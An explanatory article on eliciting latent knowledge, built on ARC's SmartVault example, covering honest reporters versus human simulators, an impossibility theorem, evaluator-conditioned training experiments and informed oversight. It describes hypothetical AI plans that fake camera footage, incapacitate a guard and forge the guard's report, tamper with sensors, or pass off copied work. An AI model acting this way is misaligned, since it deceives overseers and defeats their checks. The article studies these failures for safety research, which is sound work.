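# Improving human understanding as a route to eliciting latent knowledge

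## What the prediction model knows and its overseers cannot see

Eliciting latent knowledge is the AI safety problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its name and most of its vocabulary in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep the behaviour of powerful AI systems in line with what people want. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

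Some proposed solutions start with the human overseers rather than the AI. If overseers understood the world about as well as the AI does, they could judge its answers themselves and train it on those judgements. An example shows why anyone would try something this demanding.

### The SmartVault

The ARC report's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other moving parts), and its owners don't know how to operate them well enough to stop a clever thief, so they train an AI to do it. The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a model that takes in footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate forecast clips, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then goes through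 many action sequences and picks one whose forecast has a high predicted rating.

Some sequences are simple enough for anyone to follow, such as closing a door in the thief's face. Many are far too intricate, and a person can judge them only by the clip. But a sequence that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, produces just as good a clip as one that stops the thief. The search procedure selects sequences by how the clip looks, so even without any intent to deceive, it will tend to find fakes where faking the picture is easier than guarding the diamond.

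Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, but they don't rely on them because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all the sensors at once. Sending in a guard to look could also fail, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. The researchers also dislike that the owners would have to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from their own vault.

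The owners are hopeful because the predictor must already contain the missing fact. It correctly forecast that the camera would still show a diamond after the thief had taken it, and it could hardly have done so without somewhere representing the photograph in front of the lens. Information that the predictor has about the world but does not show in its forecasts of sensor readings is called *latent knowledge*. To get at it, the owners add a *reporter*, a further part of the network that builds on the predictor's own analysis of the situation, and train it to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owners don't need to understand how the theft worked, as long as the reporter answers "no".

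Training the reporter is difficult because nobody can supply reliable answers about thefts that nobody can detect. A natural first attempt uses only easy cases. The owners let an AI run the vault that is too clumsy to hide what happened from people, and they train the reporter on people's answers about those episodes. They then hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a much stronger AI is in charge.

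### Two reporters with the same score

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the predictor works. The ARC report assumes, for simplicity, that it performs inference in a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Each variable, or node, represents a feature of the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room or the voltage on a wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and the net specifies how probable each value of a node is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of any complete set of values. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and the proposed actions, computes the resulting probabilities for all the other nodes, and reads off the node for the coming footage. If the clip will show a diamond because somebody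 tampered with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere among those other nodes.

The report treats people as having a Bayes net too, the *human model*, with different and mostly coarser nodes. After seeing the footage and the list of actions, they infer what probably happened and answer a question from the nodes it concerns.

A reporter could produce its answers in two ways. The owners want the *direct translator*, which takes what the predictor has inferred and restates it in human terms. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while people have a single node for the diamond's whereabouts, with values like "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translation is then a simple function that finds the points where the diamond is and checks which of the human values they fall under. The other possibility is the *human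 simulator*, which takes only the footage, the actions and the forecast clip from the predictor, runs the human model on them, and gives the answer a person would reach from the same evidence.

Three episodes in the vault are enough to show where the two part ways.

| What happens | What people conclude from the clip | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief fails to get in | The diamond is safe | Safe | Safe |
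| A thief throws a cloth over the lens in plain view and takes the diamond | The diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief fixes a flawless photograph before the lens and takes the diamond | The diamond is safe | Gone | Safe |

The training set contains episodes like the first two and none like the third. Let *e* be the evidence in a clip and its actions, *H*(*e*) the answer that people infer from it, *z* the state of the world that the predictor has inferred, and *T*(*z*) the translation of that state into a human answer. Training rewards agreement with the labels, and every label is *H*(*e*) because people produced it by looking at *e*. The human simulator outputs *H*(*e*), so it scores perfectly. The direct translator outputs *T*(*z*), which equals *H*(*e*) whenever people have understood what happened. The owners chose the training episodes to make sure that people had, so the direct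 translator also scores perfectly. The score therefore does not favour the direct translator, which is the reporter the owners want. If a labeller makes a mistake, the score favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistake while the direct translator loses a point for answering correctly.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises this in two theorems. An answer counts as honest there if it gives the most probable value under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes. In one example, an AI learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the two differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The first theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes during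 training follow a learnable pattern. Every agent that performs optimally on the training objective under all conditions will then simulate the evaluator. The second covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training procedure that does not favour any agent over others that do equally well in training may then still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

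The second theorem rules out a guarantee against the bad outcome but does not establish how often that outcome occurs. It also leaves two ways out. One is to use a training procedure that favours some reporters over others, for instance by penalising a reporter for the computation it performs as well as for its answers. The ARC report discusses such ideas at length and finds a possible failure for each. The other is to prevent the evaluator from going wrong outside training, as the theorem assumes it does. This is in effect what improving human understanding is meant to achieve, and it is demanding because the theorem applies again if the evaluator errs in even one kind of situation.

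There is decent evidence for the first half of the story, that real models hold knowledge they do not report. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, restate the two reporters for language models and argue that the gap between them is empirical as well as theoretical. They point to earlier work in which signals inside a model predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. In one of their own tests, a small open model had to judge users' answers to one-digit additions, and it accepted 47.4 percent of the wrong ones. They then trained it with a note on each problem describing how suggestible the evaluator was. When the note described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, although in three of the nine training runs it kept accepting them as before. The model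 hardly needed this training to learn one-digit addition. The test does not support the second half of the story, that training on correct labels produces a human simulator, because Harris and colleagues deliberately rewarded agreement with wrong answers.

### Builder and breaker

The argument about the two reporters is one round of a game that Christiano and colleagues use as their research method. A *builder* proposes a way of training the reporter. A *breaker* describes a world in which the training might fail, here one where the predictor and the humans use different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder may then object that the breaker's world is implausible or inconsistent. If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another world. Otherwise, the builder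 needs a new proposal.

Christiano had already been working in much this way alone. His earlier essay *My research methodology* describes alternating between thinking up an algorithm and thinking up a plausible story about how it fails. In one story, which is close to the SmartVault, an AI changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody can recognise, and sends an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. In another, an AI predicted the world by simulating its physics in full detail. Christiano had to withdraw that story because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself, though a less extreme version remained plausible. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay, describes the method as largely the ordinary way of doing philosophy and recommends playing it as a cooperative game, since both players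 want the same thing.

The breaker cannot win with just any wrong answer. A reporter that is wrong because the predictor itself was fooled has hidden nothing. So the breaker has to argue for three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that it could predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it is a clear case. A thief who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years is not, and the game leaves such cases aside.
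- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is that it correctly forecasts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in the ARC report that they have no formal definition of "knows". An appendix gives some rough criteria. The most useful is the causal criterion that something in the model's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that the model makes better forecasts because of this correlation. The model's knowledge of the photograph in front of the lens easily meets this criterion. A future proposal may fail only in cases where people can reasonably dispute what the model knew, but Christiano and colleagues would count getting that far as significant progress.

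A proposal that survives must still meet two demands. The first is the *worst-case standard*, which requires the proposal to work in every plausible case, so one sound counterexample defeats it. One reason for this standard is the fear that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may stop working soon after they can, with little warning and no time to find a replacement. Another is that researchers can test an idea against a simple imaginary case much faster than they can run an experiment. The standard may be too high, since a proposal that the breaker defeats might still work well on every system that anyone builds. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and in *My research methodology* he gave about the same odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and only experimental work will matter.

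The second demand is that the method be *competitive*, meaning that training a model with it takes only a little more computation than training the same model without it. Ideally, the extra computation grows more slowly than the computation needed for training. The finished model should also run about as fast and forecast about as well as one trained without the method. This matters because somebody will build the ordinary SmartVault if the honest one costs ten times as much.

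### Do people think in Bayes nets?

Nobody has shown that human minds work as Bayes nets, and a trained neural network is unlikely to be so tidy either, which raises doubts about what an example with two Bayes nets can establish. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and expect real models to mix rules of thumb, deduction and much else that no one has thought of. They treat the Bayes net as one test case among several. A predictor could work this way without contradicting logic or physics, so a method meant to work in every plausible case must work in this one. They add that it would be strange for a method to succeed with messy minds and fail with a tidy one, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie. They also tried other simple cases, including minds that reason by deduction in propositional logic, and found much the same failures.

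The reply meets the method's requirements, but it gives much less information about how likely the failure is or when it would happen. The report concedes that messiness may change the timing. As a caricature, a method that works for tidy nets of up to a billion parameters might keep working up to a trillion in a realistic system. The simplified picture has a further limitation when the proposal is to improve the people, because it treats learning as exchanging one net for another. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real learning is much more complex. Under their rules, the builder can respond by naming a feature of human learning that the picture leaves out and insisting that the breaker's next case include it.

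The two reporters give the same answers wherever an ordinary observer would be right. Training can separate them only if somebody supplies correct answers about episodes that would fool that observer, which requires knowing something the observer does not. A person who operated the vault and chose the trick would know it. But a strong AI may choose tricks that no person would have thought of or could follow afterwards. Can people understand enough of what the predictor knows to tell the two reporters apart?

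## What labels from better-informed people can rule out

A label separates an honest reporter from an imitator only if the labeller knows something the imitator cannot reproduce, so knowing more than the observer is not quite enough. The ARC report begins with labels from the person who carried out the trick.

### The operator who plans the tampering

Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault's locks and motors by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the episode. The operator doesn't need to be cleverer than the observers, because someone who chose actions to disable the camera knows their purpose, while an observer has to infer it from the clip.

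Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer with the same knowledge studies the clip and the actions, thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond "gone". A reporter that reproduces the observer's reasoning gets this episode wrong, while the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected the tampering. Occasionally the predictor misses the tampering too, and then the direct translator is also wrong.

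Planning can give the operator a very large advantage over an equally able observer. For example, a person can write and encrypt a message in moments, but the observer would need exponential time to recover it.

### A more thorough imitator

The breaker replies that the operator used no idea that the observer lacked. If the operator explained the plan afterwards, the observer could follow every step. So a reporter could imitate an observer far more patient than any real one, who checks each of the hundred weaknesses. It would find that the actions exploit number 9 and answer "gone". This reporter still uses the human model but does better inference in it.

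The encrypted message shows that perfect inference is out of reach, but the breaker needs only a reporter that does the best inference it can. Suppose the predictor correctly forecast an innocent-looking clip because it recognised the weakness that the operator exploited. Then the available computation was enough to find the weakness, and a reporter that searches the human model should find it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator has nothing to translate and also gets the answer wrong. The label doesn't favour the direct translator in either case.

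The step from "the predictor found it" to "the reporter can find it" is the weakest part of this argument, because the search may take the reporter a great deal of computation. The direct translator can read the answer off work the predictor has already done, while the thorough imitator has to work out the answer itself by inference in the human model. A builder could therefore look for episodes that are very hard to reconstruct from the evidence but easy for the person who planned them to label, and penalize reporters for the computation they use. Christiano and colleagues regard this as one of the more promising approaches, but they worry that episodes hard enough to defeat the imitator may also defeat the predictor, as good encryption would, leaving the direct translator with no advantage.

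If training does select the thorough imitator, its answers will be truthful only about tricks that people could have thought of. Suppose a much stronger AI runs the vault and uses a fact about transistors that no human knows to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. Checking every known weakness won't reveal the attack, because the human model contains nothing that corresponds to it. The predictor represents the corruption and the direct translator reports it, but the thorough imitator answers that the diamond is safe.

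The builder next proposes teaching people the physics. Christiano and colleagues assume that AI assistants can do this safely and honestly. Once people understand the transistor effect, an operator can plan an attack that uses it and label the result correctly. Even a reporter that does perfect inference in the original human model would then give the wrong answer and be penalized. The breaker responds with a reporter that does the best inference it can in the improved human model.

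### Counting errors in a thousand episodes

Suppose the owners collect 1,000 training episodes. Ordinary observers understand what happened in 900 of them. Only the operator who planned the trick understands another 60. The last 40 use the new transistor physics, and only people who have learned that physics understand what happened. Someone who understands the episode labels it, so every label is correct. Suppose also that the predictor correctly represents what happened in every episode, and that anyone who fails to spot a trick answers "safe" when the diamond is gone.

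| Reporter | Errors on the 900 | Errors on the first 960 | Errors on all 1,000 | A later attack that nobody understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the observer | 0 | 60 | 100 | Wrong |
| Best inference in the original human model | 0 | 0 | 40 | Wrong |
| Best inference in the improved human model | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Direct translation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |

With only the 900 easy episodes, all four reporters tie. The operator's 60 labels rule out the reporter that imitates the observer, and the 40 labels based on new physics rule out the one that does its best inference in the original human model. But a reporter that imitates the better-informed humans still ties with the direct translator. Labels written by people always agree with some account of what well-informed people would conclude from the evidence, and a reporter can learn that account instead of learning to translate.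 Christiano and colleagues therefore still call a reporter a "human simulator" if it does its best inference in the best model that people could come to understand.

The labels still help, because the surviving imitator gives the right answer about every trick that anybody now understands, including 100 that would have fooled an observer. If the vault's AI never finds an attack beyond the improved human model, this reporter protects the diamond as well as the direct translator does. But such an attack is plausible, so the breaker still wins under the worst-case standard. For a real system, what matters is whether people's understanding keeps up with the predictor's, which depends partly on the resources needed to improve it.

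The count holds only if no labeller guesses. Suppose operators who had never learned the transistor physics labelled the last 40 episodes and called them all "safe". Best inference in the original human model would then have no errors. Imitation of the observer would have 60, and direct translation would have 40, all of them correct answers marked wrong. Extending training to harder cases can therefore do harm if the labellers have not learned enough to judge them.

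Friedl and colleagues point out that random mistakes do less harm than mistakes a reporter can learn to copy. If a labeller occasionally presses the wrong key, the true answer may still be the best guess at the label.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several precautions. The owners could penalise an answer only when a labeller is confident that some alternative is clearly better, so that an honest reporter is not penalised in doubtful cases. They could train an AI critic to point out ways in which the labeller might be wrong. They could also search for the few labels that most influence the reporter's behaviour in disputed cases, and recheck or discard them. If 10,000 labels were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. These precautions help only if training would choose the direct translator when the labels are perfect, and the tie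 in the table leaves that uncertain.

### The impossibility theorem

The tie in the table is an instance of what Friedl and colleagues proved about evaluators who make no mistakes in training. They describe the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for an agent's choices, and utility nodes for the score it receives. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent has that information when it chooses.

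In the running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but the report doesn't include it. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the AI's answer, but none from sunshine to the score. The developers see only the same report, so they cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining. Sunshine is *latent* for them, though the AI may still be able to infer it.

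Two people with the same data can also differ in what they can infer. In another of the paper's examples, a drone sends its owner all the data from its camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The owner can't interpret the raw lidar points, but the drone's AI can use them to judge the shapes of objects. Teaching people the transistor physics is meant to close this second kind of gap by helping them interpret evidence they already have.

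Let *Y* be the fact in question, *D* the agent's answer and *o* everything the agent observes. The answer *D* = *y* is *truthful* if *y* is the actual value of *Y*. It is *honest*, as before, if no other value *y′* is more probable in the agent's own model:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | *o*)

Honesty and truthfulness can differ. A football referee who trusts a linesman and repeats a mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call after wrongly concluding that the linesmen have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, the difference disappears for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to determine the truth. That gives developers a reason to reward true answers in the hope of getting honest ones, since they can check some answers against the world but usually cannot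 read an AI's beliefs.

The developers still need an evaluator, human or otherwise, to judge the answers. Another node, *E*, represents the evaluator's best guess about *Y*, and the agent scores 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's answer is an *evaluation simulator*, or a human simulator if the evaluator is a person.

The theorem concerns an evaluator who is always right in training but not everywhere else. Its remaining condition is that the training strategy is *indifferent* among all agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them, including the evaluation simulator.

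The proof compares two goals that an agent might have acquired:

1. One goal is to give the most probable true answer, and the other is to match the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour is optimal for both goals there.
2. Consider an agent that pursues the goal of matching the evaluator in every situation. It performs optimally in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it.
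3. Now put the agent in a situation where the evaluator is wrong. It gives the evaluator's answer, scoring 1 by its own goal and 0 by the goal of giving the true answer.

In the thousand episodes, the evaluator is whoever understood the trick, and the agent in the proof is the reporter that does its best inference in the improved human model. The attack that nobody understands is the situation outside training. The operator's 60 labels and the 40 labels based on new physics reduce the number of situations in which the evaluator would be wrong, but the theorem still applies because one such situation is enough to satisfy its condition.

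The proof is short because it assumes indifference, meaning that training may produce any agent with a perfect score. The developers then only have to find one that is dishonest. Real training procedures are unlikely to be indifferent in the everyday sense, since they favour some networks over others with the same score, but nobody knows whether they favour honest or dishonest agents here. A bias towards simple functions might favour the direct translator, which doesn't need to contain a model of human reasoning. But with a large enough predictor, translation could become more complicated than imitation.

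The result is more worrying because several of the paper's assumptions make the builder's task easier. The paper assumes that feedback in training is perfect, that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without shared variables it may be hard even to say what an honest answer is.

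The theorem does not rule out strategies that penalise reporters for their computation or examine how they reach their answers, because these strategies use information beyond the reporters' behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that such information seems necessary, since many reporters can score well in training and some of them will fail later.

They also suggest that the owners train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if *any* of them reports tampering. Only one reporter would have to be honest about a given attack. An alarm that no human would have raised deserves attention even if most reporters disagree, because the others may be imitating people. The measure fails if training rewards some reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the rest.

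### Asking for a better evaluator

If models that imitate human evaluators improve as the humans do, perhaps training could get a model to imitate an evaluator better than any human. An evaluator who was never wrong would always give the true answer, so imitating that evaluator would be as good as telling the truth. Harris and colleagues tried a version of this on one-digit addition, using notes that described the evaluator. The notes in training described evaluators who gave at least some reward for agreeing with wrong answers, and the note at the end described one who gave none. In the vault example, each training episode would carry a note saying whether an observer, an operator or someone who knew the new physics had judged it, and the final note would describe an evaluator who knows everything.

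In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on political answers written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. A note in each prompt named the point of view. They then asked the model for unbiased answers, which the training data did not include. An AI grader rated 64.8 percent of the results even-handed. The figure was 49.8 percent after the same training without the notes, and 49.4 percent when the notes didn't match the answers, so the content of the notes made the difference. The original model, without any of the biased training, reached 82.0 percent on the same request, so the notes prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data.

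That is a real gain, but both experiments required outputs of a kind the model had probably seen often, since correct sums and balanced political writing are common. No text describes a transistor effect that nobody has discovered. Given the label "somebody who knows everything", the model could report its predictor's knowledge, or it could answer as a brilliant physicist who still misses the attack would. Every training episode fits both readings, so training again doesn't determine which one the model uses at the highest level of knowledge.

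### Would a telescope change the result?

People can also learn a hidden fact by getting a better look at it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone identified it in the sky. In September 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by about one degree. In the diagram, Galle's telescope adds an arrow from the planet to his decision node, so a fact that was latent for him becomes observable.

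An evaluator who sees *Y* directly in every situation will not be wrong about it, so matching the evaluator is the same as telling the truth. This can remove a condition of the theorem for questions about *Y*. Friedl and colleagues accept that developers may sometimes improve their feedback this way, but think it unlikely that every fact of interest will ever become directly observable. The theorem still applies to questions about facts that evaluators cannot observe directly.

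The vault poses a further difficulty because someone could tamper with its sensors. The image Galle saw depended on his telescope as well as on Neptune, but Neptune does not interfere with telescopes. A new sensor's reading in the vault depends on the diamond and on anything anyone has done to the sensor, so it may track the diamond perfectly throughout training and stop doing so when a stronger AI takes over. An evaluator who trusts the reading is then wrong in a situation outside training, which is enough for the theorem to apply.

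Asking the model what an extra sensor *would* show, without installing it, doesn't avoid the problem. ARC's follow-up essay *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an AI that searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If the extra sensor had been installed, the AI would have found it and tampered with it too, so the tampered reading may be the correct answer.

Hiding what the evaluators can check might help. Christiano and colleagues recommend training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen, so that it can't be sure what the evaluators are able to find out. Suppose the owners hide a sensor that covers 10 percent of the episodes in which a flawless photograph conceals a theft. They label those episodes "gone" and mistakenly label the rest "safe". A reporter that predicts labels and can't tell which episodes the sensor covers will do best by always answering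 "safe", since that matches the label nine times in ten. If the owners discard the labels from episodes the sensor didn't cover, only "gone" labels remain, and the same reporter will do best by answering "gone". The reporter may still have learned only to predict what the hidden sensor would reveal, in which case it will give the wrong answer about a theft that the sensor also misses.

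## What overseers would have to know, and how much of it

If overseers knew everything the vault's AI knows, no trick that the AI understands would fool them. *Informed oversight* is the problem of giving overseers that knowledge, so that their rewards reflect what a system has really done.

Even an overseer more intelligent than an AI can struggle to oversee it if the AI is trying to maximize its reward, as jessicat explained in *Informed oversight*, a 2016 wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. Suppose an AI earns rewards for writing original stories and copies one from an obscure book. Its overseer may be a much better critic, but has never read the book and rewards the copy as original work. The entry's condition for avoiding this is that the overseer's estimate of an action's value be *efficient* relative to the AI, which means that the AI cannot predict whether the estimate is too high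 or too low. The example fails this condition because the AI can predict that the overseer will overrate the copied story.

If the overseer knows everything the system knows, there is a short argument that the rewards will favor the right actions. The overseer rewards each action according to how good it expects the results to be. The system picks the action with the highest reward, so the overseer expects no alternative to turn out better. Anyone who trusts the overseer's expectations over both the system's and their own must expect the same. The argument assumes that the system picks the most highly rewarded action, so it doesn't cover a system that behaves differently once nobody is rewarding it.

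### Trusting one set of beliefs over another

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what such an overseer would have to know. He called an overseer *ascription universal* if, roughly, it is better informed than any simpler computation it might have to judge.

The definition starts by ascribing beliefs to both sides. This is easy for the overseer, because people can ask it questions in a fixed language, such as English, and take its answers as its beliefs. This method would fail for someone who spoke only Spanish or who lied, but Christiano needs it to work only for the overseer.

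The computation being overseen may not answer questions, so people have to infer its beliefs from what it does. If they assume that a chess program is trying to win, its move may show that it believes Black wins a certain line of play. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 if the number were composite, it in some sense knows that 113327 is prime. Different procedures for inferring beliefs can give different results for the same computation. Christiano requires the overseer to be better informed than the computation under every reasonable procedure.

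The next step is to say what "better informed" means. It would be too much to ask that the overseer's estimate of every quantity be more accurate, because even learning a true fact can push some estimates the wrong way. Someone who learns that a thief has entered the building will become less confident that the diamond is safe, even if the thief later fails. Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the viewpoint of a third party, who has beliefs about the other two. The overseer's beliefs *E*₁ *dominate* the computation's beliefs *E*₂ if

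*E*[*X* | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)] = *E*[*E*₁[*X*] | Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂)]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols have these meanings:

- *E* gives the third party's expectations, and the vertical bar means "given that".
- *X* is anything with a numerical value that stays within limits. It could be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't, in which case its expected value is the probability that the diamond is there.
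- *E*₁[*X*] is the overseer's own expectation of *X*. The third party may not know it, and so has expectations about it too.
- Φ(*E*₁, *E*₂) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, for example that the overseer gives the diamond a probability of about 0.5. A nice property is simple to define, and if it holds, knowing finitely many of the expectations to limited precision is enough to confirm it. Without some such condition, the definition could run into paradoxes of self-reference.

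In words, whatever the third party learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate of *X* is the value they expect the overseer to give.

Suppose the overseer can't tell what happened in 100 episodes at the vault, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the diamond being there in each. The beliefs ascribed to the predictor put the probability at 0.98 in 50 of these episodes and at 0.02 in the other 50, and the third party thinks these figures are about right. If the third party learns only that the overseer said 0.5, both sides of the equation equal 0.5. The overseer passes this test because its estimates are right on average. But if the third party also learns that the predictor's figure is 0.02, the left side falls to 0.02 while the right side stays at 0.5, so the equation fails and the overseer does not dominate the predictor. To do so, the overseer would have to learn whatever lets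 the predictor separate the two groups of episodes.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, since there is always a larger computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with one overseer, *A*[*C*], for each computation *C*. In the idealized version, *A*[*C*] depends only on how complex *C* is, but in the practical version it can also use *C* as a hint, for instance by inspecting a neural network's internal activity during training. The family is ascription universal if, for every *C*, the beliefs that *A*[*C*] reports dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable procedure ascribes to *C*. Christiano would like *A*[*C*] to be only slightly more powerful than *C*, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's program with a modest slowdown. He arrived at the definition by asking whether debate or amplification could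 provide such overseers.

### Deduction, simulation and alien reasoning

*Towards formalizing universality* applies the definition to three computations. Each searches through many programs for one that correctly answers a set of old questions, then uses that program to answer new ones. The overseer can see the old questions and their answers.

In the easiest case, the program makes short deductions from axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he lies. The overseer can follow the same deductions and work out how probable the known answers would be if the axioms were true. Suppose the overseer initially gave the axioms a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, and the known answers are 10,000 times as probable if the axioms are true as if they are false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the axioms are true rise to about ten to one. The overseer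 can then apply the axioms to new questions and deduce everything the program does.

The second program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob, atom by atom. The overseer can again confirm the physics by checking that it fits the record, but nothing in a list of atomic positions is labeled as Alice or Bob. To learn what the simulation implies about them, the overseer must search for a *bridging hypothesis*, a rule that links arrangements of atoms to facts about people. A good rule will explain other facts the overseer already knows about people, which is evidence for it. Christiano hopes that finding the rule isn't much harder than finding the physics was, because physics that accurately predicts what people do must already encode part of the link.

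The third program is meant to represent reasoning that works but would seem alien to people. It forecasts, say, whether the stock market will rise today. To do this, it fills in a square table of numbers. Each row and its matching column stand for an uncertain proposition, but the program doesn't include labels for the propositions. The entry where row *i* meets column *j* serves as the probability that propositions *i* and *j* are both true, so the entries must obey certain constraints. For example, if propositions *i* and *j* together imply *k*, the entry for *i* and *j* can't be larger than the entry for *i* and *k*. Among the tables that meet these constraints, the program picks the one that maximizes the logarithm of the determinant, and it takes its forecast from the top left entry.

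Anyone can learn from the record that the corner entry is a good forecast. The other entries are the ones that matter for latent knowledge, because one of them might concern tampering, but it is much harder to find out what they are about and whether to believe them. There is a mathematical argument for why the tables should tend to be accurate, but the overseer can't count on finding it. Finding the argument may be harder than finding the program, and an intelligible version may be much longer than the program. Other methods that work may have no such argument.

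Christiano suggests comparing two explanations of the program's success. The first is that reading the rows in a certain way happens to produce good forecasts, and the second is that the tables, read this way, describe the world. The second explains both the good forecasts and why the program's constraints agree with what people already know about those propositions. A careful Bayesian overseer might therefore find it more probable and come to trust the other entries. Christiano calls this discussion speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to such a case. He is more worried about opaque methods that simply work than about an AI that designs a new method by reasoning, because an overseer that understood the reasoning would also see why the AI trusts its design.

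### What the definition leaves informal

The biggest gap in the definition is the word "reasonable" in "reasonable procedure". Christiano's guiding idea is that the procedure for ascribing beliefs must not do the difficult reasoning itself. If it credits a program that answers "yes" to everything with believing a difficult theorem, the theorem came from the procedure, not the program. Foolish ascriptions like this don't make the overseer's task harder, since there is no reason to expect the resulting beliefs to be accurate. A reader of the essay objected that behaviour doesn't in general determine an agent's beliefs unless the observer makes assumptions about how rational the agent is. But the definition doesn't require finding one correct set of beliefs, because the overseer has to compete with all the reasonable ascriptions. When another reader asked whether a program that adds two numbers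 has beliefs about addition, Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming any fact of the matter about what a system believes.

The demand to compete with all reasonable ascriptions is clear only if people agree on which ones are reasonable. In the Alice and Bob example, if finding the bridging hypothesis counts as hard work, the simulation has no beliefs about Alice, and an overseer can pass the test while knowing nothing about her. The same goes for a predictor that tracks the contents of every point in space and has no separate concept of a diamond. Christiano assumes "for the moment" that some reasonable procedure does ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob, but he doesn't say how to settle the matter.

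Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each agent a single model of the world and reading its beliefs from that model. They cite a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that partly supports this approach. According to the theorem, an agent that acts optimally under every change to its environment must have learned how causes and effects are connected there. Suppose the weather AI learns that the wind gauge supplying its reports has jammed at "no wind". If its score depends on the actual weather, a capable AI will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. That change is good evidence that it represents the wind separately from the gauge. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given, and Friedl and colleagues can do without a bridging hypothesis only because they assume shared variables.

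*Towards formalizing universality* requires the third party *E* to adopt the overseer's estimate of every quantity, so the overseer has to know every fact that *E* knows. It would fail if it didn't know a random number *E* had just thought up. A debate that Christiano judges might be universal from his point of view, but one that Alice judges cannot be, unless he believes that she knows everything he does. So a company's engineers could conclude that their AI serves its users well, and users with different beliefs could reasonably disagree.

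Christiano accepts this as a defect and suspects a better definition would appeal to justified belief, which philosophers have not defined well enough for the purpose. The defect also affects proposals that protect human judges by showing them only simple inputs, because those judges can't use some of what they know. One would then have to assess the overseer from an equally limited viewpoint. Christiano thinks people should be fairly reassured to learn that, if they knew little chemistry, they would expect an AI to do well. But that AI might still cause a disaster any chemist could have foreseen, so the limited viewpoint itself needs a defence.

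Finally, dominance concerns what the third party expects, and people who expect to be safe can be wrong. A computation may rely on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Dominance does remove one specific reason for fear, that the computation might know of a weakness the overseer has missed. If the computation proposes a computer design with a back door that it knows will work, the overseer knows about the back door too.

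### Facts and workings

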